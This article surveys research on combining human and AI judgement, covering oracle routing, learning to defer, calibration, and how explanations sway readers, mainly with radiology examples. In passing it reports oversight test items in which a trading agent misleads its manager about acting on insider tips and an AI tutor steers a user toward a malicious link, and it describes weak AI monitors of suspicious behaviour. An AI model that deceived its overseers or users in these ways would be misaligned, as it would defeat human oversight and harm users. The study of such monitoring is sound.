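Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured these quantities on 3,957 items with 416 raters recruited online. The items were questions that someone overseeing an AI system might face, such as whether an assistant's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Three people answered each item without help, and the researchers took the most common answer as the human answer. The table compares these human answers with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

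| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The opportunity is 12.7% and the risk is 15.5%. The oracle router would be right on 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0% of the items. That is 15.5 points better than the people and 12.7 points better than the model, so the pair can gain at most 12.7 points over the better of the two.

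Nobody could have worked this out from the two accuracies. If people had been right only on items that the model also got right, they could still have scored 62.5%, and the possible gain would have been zero. If the two had never been wrong together, it would have been 34.7 points. Shi and colleagues measure the overlap by comparing the share of items that both got wrong with the share to expect if their errors were unrelated:

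*C* = Pr(*H* = 0, *A* = 0) − Pr(*H* = 0) × Pr(*A* = 0) = 22.0% − 37.5% × 34.7% ≈ 9.0%.

With unrelated errors, the opportunity would have been 62.5% × 34.7%, or 21.7%. The overlap takes 9 points off this, leaving 12.7%.

Pairing a model with a second model costs less than pairing it with a person, but models tend to fail on the same items. On the test items, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, against 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. An oracle choosing between people and one of the models would have been right on 78% to 79% of these items, and one choosing between the two models on 75%. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though they were less accurate overall, so the most accurate partner available isn't necessarily the best one for a model.

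The study's 12.7% is a poor guess for other tasks for two reasons. The researchers rejected datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more, because they wanted room for improvement. They also used three people per item, and three people voting are usually more accurate than one. A hospital that plans to have one radiologist read each scan should therefore test with one radiologist per scan. Unequal panel sizes nearly misled Shi and colleagues too. Assistance looked harmful partly because the assisted panels had three answers per question, while old data had left some unassisted panels with about seven.

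Opportunity also includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss is right on half of a model's errors, so a coin paired with a model that is right 65.3% of the time has an opportunity of about 17%, higher than the people's 12.7%. No practical rule could capture any of that gain, because nothing distinguishes the lucky tosses from the others. Many of the study's questions had more than two possible answers, which makes lucky guesses less likely, but some of the people's 12.7% is probably luck too. A designer can check by giving the questions the model got wrong to a second group of people. If they get mostly the same ones right, the first group's right answers probably came from knowledge rather than luck.

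### How much of the gain the tested methods collected

Shi and colleagues tried two sensible kinds of assistance, both meant to make people think instead of just accepting an answer. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason, and the person chose. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts, answered the ones where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person.

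Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without assistance, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the divided questions. But people became much worse at correcting the models' errors. On items that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with its candidate answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided questions. On items that the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the candidate answers and 11.5 points with the divided questions.

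As a result, the ceiling, which is the oracle router's accuracy, fell from 78.0% to 72.4%. The opportunity is the model's error rate times people's accuracy on those errors, so with the candidate answers it was 34.7% × 20.6%, or about 7.1%. People's overall accuracy changed by less than one point, so looking only at that figure would have hidden the drop.

In one item, a trading agent had bought shares after tips from an insider. It told its manager that it had considered the tips but had not acted on them directly. The reference answer, which is arguable, was that the message was not deceptive, and all three unassisted people gave that answer. The three people who saw candidate answers, which included both possibilities, all chose "deceptive", two with only middling confidence and the third with less. Having the right answer on the screen often didn't help. On this item's dataset, when Sonnet's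 top-ranked candidate was wrong and another was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time.

People may not have been randomly assigned to the different kinds of assistance, so some of these changes may reflect who took part. Even so, the falls were notably similar for two methods that used different models.

Assistance changes what people answer. The other approach is to collect the person's and the model's answers independently and then choose between them, mostly by comparing confidence. Shi and colleagues tested this in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and pairing. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

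Weak confidence scores were part of the problem. A useful score has good *discrimination*, meaning it separates right answers from wrong ones. One measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On this measure, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 73%, Gemini's 68%, and agreement among the three people 64%. One of the fitted rules always chose Gemini's answer, so it missed all 418 test items on which people would have corrected Gemini. Methods that train a system to defer to people may do better, but the trained rules in this study didn't consistently beat the better source either.

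A designer can make a more realistic estimate than the oracle's by using only what a rule could know before it chooses. Sort the cases into recognisable groups, and in each group follow whichever source is more accurate there. If group *k* contains a share *w* of the cases, and people and the model are right on shares *h* and *a* of it, the accuracy of this rule is

Σ *w*ₖ × max(*h*ₖ, *a*ₖ).

In Shi and colleagues' published test results, with the eight datasets as the groups, people did better than Sonnet on household-robot safety and, very slightly, on lie detection, and Sonnet did better on the rest. Using whichever did better on each dataset would give the right answer on about 68% of the test items, compared with 67% for Sonnet alone and 79% for the oracle. Shi and colleagues' best confidence rules for Sonnet and unassisted people also gained about one point, so each approach achieved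 roughly a twelfth of the possible gain.

Finer groups can do much better. On a set of 1,227 questions about world cultures, Sonnet and people marked several proposed answers to each question true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one answer true, people were right and Sonnet wrong 96 times, and the reverse happened 23 times. When Sonnet marked exactly one answer true, it was right and people wrong 133 times, and the reverse happened 20 times. Following people only when Sonnet marked more than one answer true would add 73 correct answers to Sonnet's total, or about six percentage points. But the researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the results. Nearly all the questions also had exactly one true answer, and telling Sonnet so might have fixed many of the same errors without human help.

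### Why people and models make different mistakes

In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why a person and a model make different mistakes. They may have different information, as when a radiologist has read a patient's notes and the model has only the image. Or they may have the same information but differ in their ability to use it. A model can detect slight variations in an image that a person would overlook, while a person can often make sense of something unusual after seeing very few examples.

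They tested the first source with house prices. A model predicted the prices of 15 houses from their location, size and number of rooms, with an average error of $163,080. People estimated each price, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final estimate. Half of them also saw a photograph of each house, which the model never received.

| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
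|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Pair | $160,095 | $148,009 |

The pair clearly beat the model when people had photographs, but the comparison was inconclusive when they didn't. People working alone with photographs were still much worse than the model, so their contribution to the pair came from houses where the picture revealed something that the other data didn't. This is one of the better demonstrations that a weaker partner can help a stronger one. It doesn't show that giving the photographs to a person was the best way to use them, because the researchers didn't test a model that also received them.

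In the second experiment, which varied ability, people classified 15 distorted photographs of objects such as aeroplanes and dogs, with help from one of two models. The researchers had trained one model normally and the other, complementary model with people's answers as well as the correct ones, so that it would learn to correctly classify images that people found difficult. Both models were wrong on about 27% of the photographs, and people alone on about 30%. Pairs with the ordinary model were wrong 25% of the time, and pairs with the complementary model 15%.

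The choice of photographs accounts for part of that improvement. Hemmer and colleagues selected 15 images on which the complementary and ordinary models were equally accurate but made different errors. On the full test set, the complementary model was wrong 34% of the time and the ordinary one 27%. A developer who trains a model to complement people may therefore have to accept one that is less accurate on its own, which matters a good deal if the people are sometimes absent or stop paying attention.

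Hemmer and colleagues also point out that a pair can find an answer that neither side had, which an oracle router can't do. In their illustration, a model gets 13 of 25 cases wrong, a person gets 15 wrong, and both are wrong on 5, so choosing perfectly between their answers would leave 5 errors. Discussion might correct some of those, for instance if the person sees which part of a scan the model relied on and connects it with the patient's history. But discussion can also spoil answers that were right. In both of their experiments the net effect was negative, so it would be unwise to plan on beating the oracle router.

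### Choosing the person, the model or a combination

A screening unit can make its own table of the four outcomes from old scans with known results. The radiologist reads the scans without the model's output but with the notes she would normally have, and the unit runs the model on the same scans. With 500 cases, an opportunity of 12.7% has a margin of error of about three points either way. Because cancer is rare among the women screened, the unit needs to include many extra cancers and count them separately from the healthy women. It can then weight the results by how common each group is and by the harm done by a miss or a needless recall, so a small opportunity among the cancers may matter more than a large one among the healthy women.

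If the opportunity is close to zero, or no greater than luck would explain, the person adds little and the unit should use the model alone where it responsibly can. If the risk is close to zero, the model adds little and the radiologist should work alone. If both are substantial, a combination is worth trying only if information available at the time of the decision indicates whose answer to follow. Without that information, it is safer to use whichever of the two is better alone. Where the law requires a doctor to decide, the combination only has to beat the doctor alone.

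For a person who reviews a model's answers, there is a simple test. Suppose the model is wrong on a share *e* of cases. The person corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Counting all errors equally, the pair beats the model only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 30% of a model's errors. If the model is wrong 35% of the time, she can spoil up to 16% of its right answers before the pair does worse than the model alone. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, that limit falls to about 1.6%. A reviewer who improved results last year can therefore make them worse after a model upgrade, even if she corrects and spoils answers at the same rates as before.

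This seems to happen in practice. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) compared language models' work on consulting, data-analysis and management tasks before and after people revised it. Revision raised the grades of weaker models' drafts from about 3.3–3.7 to about 4.3. It didn't improve intermediate models' drafts, and it lowered the grades of the strongest models' drafts, which had started at 5 to 6. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), averaging the best human forecaster's predictions of new ventures' success with the best model's did no better than using the model alone. The same was true of every other pairing of a person and a model.

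Improving a model doesn't always make people less useful or the pair better. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes a model's value alone from what it adds to a particular person's knowledge. If a model improves only on cases the radiologist already gets right, its accuracy rises, but she learns nothing new from the improvement. The opportunity shrinks and the risk stays the same. If the model improves on cases she gets wrong, the risk grows, which means she has more to gain from it.

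People's accuracy also changes over time. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), unassisted fact-checkers improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy with practice. Assistance that had helped earlier then made no significant difference.

Differences in information will probably outlast differences in ability, since even a better model can't use a patient's history it hasn't been given. But the unit should ask whether it could give the model that history before it creates a permanent role that depends on the gap. It should also repeat the measurement whenever it changes the model, because the old table will only describe how people performed with the previous one.

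## Routing each case to a person or to the model

When a screening unit's radiologist and model make different mistakes, the unit still needs a rule for deciding whose answer to use on each scan. The simplest rule uses only the model's confidence. More demanding rules also use a prediction of how well the radiologist would do on the same scan, or combine both answers.

### Confidence thresholds

In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when it is confident enough and leaves the other cases to someone else. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and asking a person costs a fixed amount *c*. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, the expected cost of using its answer is 1 − *p*, so it should keep the case only if

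*p* > 1 − *c*.

If we count an error as five times as bad as asking the radiologist, the model handles only the scans where its estimated chance of being correct is above 80%.

If one kind of error is worse than the other, the rule has two limits. In the earlier example, a miss is 49 times as bad as a needless recall. If asking the radiologist is half as bad as a needless recall, clearing a woman is the best option when her risk of cancer is below about 1%, and recalling her is best when it is above 50%. The radiologist reads the scans in between. A unit that can't weigh the radiologist's time against errors can instead decide how many scans the radiologist can read and set the limits to produce that number.

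A threshold is easy to set up because it requires no data about the radiologist. But *c* has to account for her mistakes as well as her time, so a fixed *c* implies that she is equally likely to be wrong on every scan. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a melanoma-detection model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A threshold would send these cases to a doctor, which is a mistake if the doctor is even worse at recognising them.

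### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues proposed training the model to reduce the errors of the whole system, including those people make on the cases it hands over. They called this *learning to defer* and showed that it is equivalent to training with a fixed penalty for deferring when the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the system's loss as follows. Let *x* be the information the model has about a case, *y* the correct answer, *f*(*x*) the model's answer and *m* the person's. A router *r*(*x*) equals 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the model keeps it. Then

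*L* = E[ 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} × 1{*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} × 1{*m* ≠ *y*} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over cases. *L* is simply the share of cases that the system gets wrong. To make it as small as possible, the model should give its most probable answer on the cases it keeps, and hand over a case when

Pr(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max *p*(*y* | *x*).

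A case should go to the person if she is at least as likely as the model to get it right. The invented scans below show how this rule differs from an 80% threshold.

| Scan | Model's chance of being right | Radiologist's chance | 80% threshold | Optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very dense tissue | 70% | 60% | Radiologist | Model |
| Very faint specks of calcium | 75% | 55% | Radiologist | Model |
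| Round shadow that older images may explain | 90% | 96% | Model | Radiologist |
| Scar from an old operation | 85% | 98% | Model | Radiologist |

If scans like these came in equal numbers, the threshold would be right 72.5% of the time and the optimal rule about 85%. The model alone would be right 80% of the time and the radiologist alone about 77%, so the threshold is worse than either working alone. Both rules send her half the scans, so the optimal rule takes no more of her time.

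The rule can also account for the radiologist's time. If the time for each reading counts as 0.1 errors, she should get only the scans on which her chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than 10 percentage points. The scan with the scar still goes to her, but the one with the round shadow now stays with the model.

The router has to estimate the radiologist's chance of being right from the data it receives. If a woman's notes mention a lump and only the radiologist has the notes, the router can't distinguish that woman's scan from others that look similar, so it can only use the radiologist's average success on such scans. Giving the router the answers from a short symptom questionnaire might therefore help more than a better training method.

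### Training the router

The loss *L* is awkward to minimise directly. A tiny adjustment to a neural network usually changes none of its decisions, so the error count gives no hint of which way to adjust. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a *surrogate loss*, a smoother quantity with the same best solution. They treat "defer" as one more answer the network can give. If *q* is the share of its confidence that the network assigns to each option, including "defer", the loss on one training case is

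−log *q*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} × log *q*(defer).

When the person was wrong on a training case, only the first term counts, and training pushes the network towards the correct answer. When the person was right, training also pushes it towards deferring. If *w* is the person's chance of being right on a given case, the best possible network gives "defer" a share of *w*/(1 + *w*) and gives each answer its true probability divided by 1 + *w*. Because every share has the same divisor, the option with the largest share is the one most likely to be right.

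For the scar, the model's two answers have probabilities of 85% and 15%, and *w* is 98%. Dividing all three by their sum, 1.98, gives shares of about 43% and 8% for the answers and 49% for deferring, so the network defers. For the dense tissue, the shares are about 44%, 19% and 38%, so the network classifies the scan itself.

A simpler method is to train the classifier by itself, train a second model to predict whether the person will be right, and send each case to whichever is more likely to be right. With enough data and flexible enough models, this also leads to the optimal rule. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier can't adapt to the person. They imagine two groups of patients and a classifier that can only separate diseases with a straight line. The expert diagnoses the larger group perfectly, but no straight line can separate the diseases in it. A classifier trained by itself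 compromises between the groups and does badly on both. One trained with the router would ignore the larger group, which the router would send to the expert, and do well on the smaller group.

This argument matters most when the model is simple or the data are scarce. A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually can't retrain it, so the simpler method is the practical choice. That method needs only a set of old scans, each with the correct answer, the model's score and the radiologist's unaided decision.

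The guarantee for the surrogate loss also assumes that training can choose among all possible functions, but a real network can represent only some of them. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that, with a limited set of functions, the earlier surrogate losses may miss a perfect classifier and router even when the set contains them. More computing power may not solve this, because in 2023 Mozannar and other colleagues proved that finding an accurate classifier and router is computationally hard even when both are linear and a perfect pair exists. In practice, developers settle for a good router and check it on cases they kept out of training.

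### Combining both answers

A router discards one of the two answers, though it may contain useful evidence. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) combines both answers instead. In the study, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear and oven, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers sorted the same photographs and gave a probability for every category. The researchers fitted a statistical model to photographs with known answers to estimate how accurate people and classifiers were, how their confidence related to accuracy, and how strongly their judgements were correlated. For a new photograph, the statistical model calculated the most probable category from both answers.

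Combining a person's judgement with a model's can produce an answer that neither ranked first, which routing cannot do. In a simplified example, a classifier gives "cat" 45%, "dog" 40% and "bear" 15%, while a person's judgement amounts to 15%, 40% and 45%. If the categories are equally common and the two make independent errors, Bayes' rule combines the judgements by multiplying the two probabilities for each category and rescaling the results to total 100%. "Dog" then gets 54% and the others 23% each.

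Steyvers and colleagues measured how much each side's confidence contributed.

| Information used in the combination | Accuracy, least distorted photographs | Accuracy, most distorted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Answers and people's confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Answers and classifiers' confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Answers and both kinds of confidence | 92.7% | 72.2% |
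| All of these, plus typical errors for each category | 93.3% | 74.8% |

The classifiers' confidence helped more than people's, probably because it covered all 16 categories while people rated only the one they chose. Once the classifiers' probabilities were available, people's ratings added little on the clearer photographs, but they added 1.5 points on the worst ones, which is worth the one extra click a rating takes.

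In this study, "complementarity" is used unusually to mean that a person and a classifier together outperform both two people and two classifiers. Mixed pairs often did, because their judgements were less correlated (about 0.4) than those of two people (about 0.7) or two classifiers (0.65 to 0.75). The advantage held only when the person and the classifier were about equally accurate.

Combination is less promising for a yes-or-no decision, where there is no third answer. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a combined probability between the two original ones can't beat the oracle router under most standard measures of error. It can still beat the better of the two sources, which is enough for a hospital. The larger drawback is that a person has to judge every case, so combining answers saves no labour.

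### Calibration and discrimination

All these methods depend on confidence scores, and a score can look excellent but be useless for routing. Suppose a model is right on 70% of scans and reports 70% confidence on every one. Its *calibration* is perfect, since its confidence matches how often it is right. But it has no *discrimination*. Right and wrong answers get the same score, so a threshold can only send the radiologist all the scans or none of them.

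Suppose another model reports 99% confidence whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong. If it is wrong on 30% of scans, it is badly calibrated, but sending every scan scored below 97% to a person would still flag all its errors. A developer could also correct its calibration by comparing its scores with its record on old scans. The same comparison can't repair the first model, because its scores don't distinguish one scan from another.

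Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found this problem when GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether another AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. One confidence score, based on how often the model repeated the same answer, differed from the model's accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average. Recalibration reduced the difference to about 5 points, but the probability that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one stayed at 51%, barely better than chance.

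A router should send the radiologist the scans that she reads better than the model does. A score that predicts the model's errors well may not be enough to identify them. If she fails on the same scans as the model, even a score that predicts its errors perfectly will send her only scans that she will also get wrong. A developer therefore has to test the score against the radiologist's answers as well as the model's.

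### The no-free-lunch theorem

It might seem that two well-calibrated sources could safely share the work by following whichever was more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this can fail badly. Their theorem concerns yes-or-no decisions for which all errors count equally. Two or more agents each give a perfectly calibrated probability, and a fixed, non-random rule turns these probabilities, and nothing else, into an answer. A rule is *reliable* if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent. The theorem says that every reliable rule must always follow the same agent, except possibly when some agent gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (If the chosen agent gives exactly 50%, the rule may answer either way but must always choose the same way.)

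The following 100 invented scans show what can go wrong.

| Radiologist's probability of cancer | Model's probability | Scans | Scans with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | One third | 10 | 0 |
| One third | 75% | 10 | 0 |
| 75% | 75% | 30 | 30 |
| One third | One third | 50 | 20 |

The radiologist and the model are both calibrated. Each gives a 75% probability of cancer to 40 scans, of which 30 have cancer, and a probability of one third to the other 60, of which 20 do. Each alone would be right on 70 of the 100 scans. They disagree on 20 scans, none of which has cancer. The rule follows whichever is more confident, which on these scans is the one that gives 75%, so it answers "cancer" and is wrong on all 20. It gets only 60 scans right overall. Averaging the probabilities gives the same result, because the average of 75% and one third is above 50%.

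Knowing how well each source is calibrated isn't enough to tell what happens when they disagree. A unit with a record of past disagreements would see that it should answer "no cancer" in those cases, and would get 80 scans right. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning to defer, which uses such a record. Peng and colleagues also note that collaboration can work if the sources make independent errors, but a radiologist and a model looking at the same image are unlikely to do so.

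The exception for certainty suggests an arrangement in which one party decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. Peng and colleagues compare this to automated line calls in tennis. Being 95% sure is not enough for a guarantee, because the true rate may be quite different when the other party disagrees.

The theorem is about worst cases, so it does not show that simple rules usually fail. A unit works in one setting and can measure how a rule performs there. It needs to do this before adopting the rule, even when calibration is good.

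### Limited time and changing reviewers

If the optimal rule sends the radiologist more scans than she can read, the unit should rank them by how much she is likely to help and give her as many from the top as she has time for. If she had time for only one of the four scans in the earlier example, she should read the scar, where she adds 13 points, even though the model is least confident about the dense tissue. This is equivalent to raising the expected benefit required to send her a scan until the queue is short enough. Some training methods now account for workload. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites one from 2025 that controls how much work goes to whom and works when some expert answers are missing.

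When the router gives a scan to the model, the unit doesn't learn how well the radiologist would have read it, just as a bank doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Sending her a small random share of those scans would show whether the router needs to change.

The routing may also change her accuracy. Madras and colleagues treat the person as fixed, and they simulated the decision-makers in their experiments. A real radiologist who receives only difficult scans may tire sooner, or may expect cancer more often because she knows why she received them. In a 2022 study using images from wildlife cameras, Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues found that people were more accurate when they knew that the model had deferred a case to them but did not see its prediction. Estimates of her accuracy should therefore come from people working under the planned arrangement, so a pilot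 has to follow the first calculation from old scans.

### Evidence on routing

The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues described in 2023. It learns from past cases whether to rely on a model or on clinicians for each range of the model's score. On past UK breast screening cases, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, with the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. These results were calculated from existing decisions, so no clinician worked on cases that the system had deferred to them.

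Routing did less well in a later test on a wider range of tasks. Xu and colleagues assembled 1,886 questions from nine datasets covering expert knowledge, logic puzzles, finding facts, understanding long texts and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer. At least three people from a pool of 420 recruited online also answered each question. The researchers dropped one dataset on which the model was almost always right, used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate the confidence scores and set thresholds, and tested the routing rules on the other 952.

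People were right on 49.9% of the test questions, the model on 68.9%, and the best routing rules on 69.3%. Routing therefore got four more questions right than the model alone. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so this result is not evidence that routing helped.

The gain was tiny partly because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The confidence scores also didn't identify those questions well. The rules used the model's answer on 93% to 99% of questions, which was sensible because the model was much more accurate than people. On the deception datasets, where people's accuracy came closest to the model's, the model's confidence was useless for finding its errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues had similarly poor results from confidence-based routing in their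 experiment with Claude and Gemini.

The kind of question may be a better basis for routing than confidence. In one deception dataset, people noticed when an assistant was manoeuvring someone into giving up an email address, while the model detected suspicious links. In a fact-finding dataset, all 12 questions that people got right and the model got wrong needed only one search. The model was better at questions that required several facts in sequence. Routing by type of threat or number of steps might use these differences, but the researchers noticed them after seeing the answers, and some of the groups are very small.

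The participants were not experts, and they could consult other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. Specialists might have corrected many more errors on the science questions. Newer models than GPT-5-mini would leave fewer errors to correct.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. In *top-2 assistance*, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual people's accuracy on 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions the model had got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, people's accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance, and they still adopted one of the model's suggestions in 61% of cases.

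This result is somewhat better than the one Shi and colleagues reported, where participants became much worse at correcting the model's errors after seeing candidate answers. Xu and colleagues used only questions that were difficult for the model. Unassisted people were right on 19% of the questions the model got wrong, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

Their other method routed parts of a question instead of the whole. The model divided each question into smaller tasks, kept the ones it was confident about and gave the others to a person. This helped with questions that required several searches, raising the accuracy of people's majority answer from 45% to 55% on a set of 20. On the 17 deception questions, the method was wrong every time. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get the user to click a malicious link, and the model divided the conversation into ten tasks about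 gardening. None of the tasks was to judge whether the tutor was suspicious, so the person had no chance to say that it was.

### Assigning cases or assisting readers

One possible alternative to routing cases is to show a radiologist the model's output on every scan and let her decide when to follow it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The study varied whether the radiologists saw the model's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The ground truth was the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the history, so accuracy in this study means agreement with specialists.

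The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so its predictions could have helped most of them. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the predictions, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Giving them the clinical history, which the model lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines opposite effects. The predictions helped readers when the model was confident that a condition was absent, but made them do worse when the model was uncertain. A perfectly rational reader would do no worse, on average, after seeing an uninformative prediction, because they could ignore it.

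Agarwal and colleagues explain the harm with a model of how the radiologists changed their minds. It expresses beliefs as odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the model's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds).

An ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the model's evidence adds to her own. In the best-fitting estimates, the radiologists gave the model's evidence much less weight (*b* = 0.26) than their own (*d* = 0.88). They also treated the model's evidence as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

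Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and raises her estimate to 40%. The model also gives 40% because of the same shadow, so she has learned nothing new and should stay at 40%. But a rise from 10% to 40% multiplies the odds by six, and if she treats this as fresh evidence, the fitted formula puts her new estimate at about 53%. She now thinks the condition is more likely than not because she has counted the shadow twice. If her only mistake were giving the model too little weight, its predictions would still help her, though less than they could.

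For each prediction, the researchers then calculated whether it was best to leave the case to the model, give it to a radiologist without the prediction, or give it to a radiologist with the prediction, allowing for the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was the model alone or the radiologist alone. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports a similar recommendation from the cardiologist Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar. This is not independent support, because Rajpurkar co-authored the radiology experiment.

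The case for assigning scans is strongest when the model is uncertain. A confidence threshold sends these scans to the radiologist, who did worse on them when she saw the model's prediction. A unit that uses a threshold should therefore consider hiding the score when it hands over a scan, which is consistent with the result from the wildlife images.

Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion is less secure as a general rule. The model was an academic one first published in 2019, and about 48% of the radiologists did improve on the main conditions with its help. The researchers also did not test the division of cases in practice, with radiologists who knew that a model had decided the rest. They calculate that if radiologists combined the model's prediction correctly with their own judgement, many more patients would be best served by a radiologist who sees it. The argument for keeping the two apart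 therefore depends on how well people use the predictions, which training and a better design might change.

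## Choosing what the person is shown and when

In the chest X-ray experiment, a model that was more accurate than most radiologists did not improve their average accuracy. Presenting its output differently may be part of the remedy. A screen could show a verdict ("recall"), a probability (8%), or either one with an explanation. For a diagnosis with many possible answers, it could list several candidates or show a *prediction set*, a short list built to contain the right answer in a stated share of cases. It could also leave out the verdict and show only evidence, such as a marked spot next to the same area on an earlier mammogram. The designer also has to decide whether to show any of this before or after the radiologist forms her own opinion.

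### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help people tell when a model is wrong by showing them its reasoning. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), using tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, such as judging whether a review was favourable. People did better when they saw the model's answers, but adding explanations brought no further improvement and made them more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest that this happens because checking an explanation takes effort, so people tend to treat its presence as a sign that the model is competent.

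Language models write more persuasive explanations than older systems could. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the model was right on ten of them. A bare prediction with a confidence figure raised people's accuracy by 8.6 points where the model was right and lowered it by 14.6 points where it was wrong. With a language model's explanation, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss 21.1. Because the model was usually right, accuracy rose more overall with the explanation (7.7 points) than with the bare prediction (4.8 points), though that difference could be due to chance. On these figures, the explanation would do worse than the bare prediction if the model were right less than about 58% of the time.

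The same researchers gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming skin diseases in free text. Wrong advice barely lowered the physicians' accuracy, but they had little accuracy to lose, since their first answer was right in only 11.5% of cases without help. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, presents the result as clinicians catching the model's mistakes. That may be partly right, since medical students relied on the model more than physicians did on the same task. Zewe also reports that physicians did best when shown only a prediction, though their advantage of about eight points over physicians who saw a language model's explanation was not statistically significant.

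A randomised trial with 111 medical students found harm and no clear benefit from showing them explanations. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group of 37 saw no explanations, another saw correct ones, and the third saw plausible explanations that the researchers had designed to lead to a particular wrong answer. Solan (2026) reports these results in *Study: AI misinformation ‘significantly’ lowers diagnostic accuracy*.

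| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence, on a three-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that were the targeted one | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Students with misleading explanations chose the targeted answer on about 64% of all questions, and were as confident as students with correct explanations. These figures imply that students would do no better with a model's explanations than without them if 86% of the explanations were correct and the rest were misleading.

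However, it is hard to generalise from this trial to ordinary use. Questions of this kind usually have four or five options, so 21% is close to what guessing would produce. It is also unclear why students followed misleading explanations so readily but gained almost nothing from correct ones. Each group saw only correct or only misleading explanations, whereas a real model produces a mixture. In another randomised trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than unaided students or the model alone.

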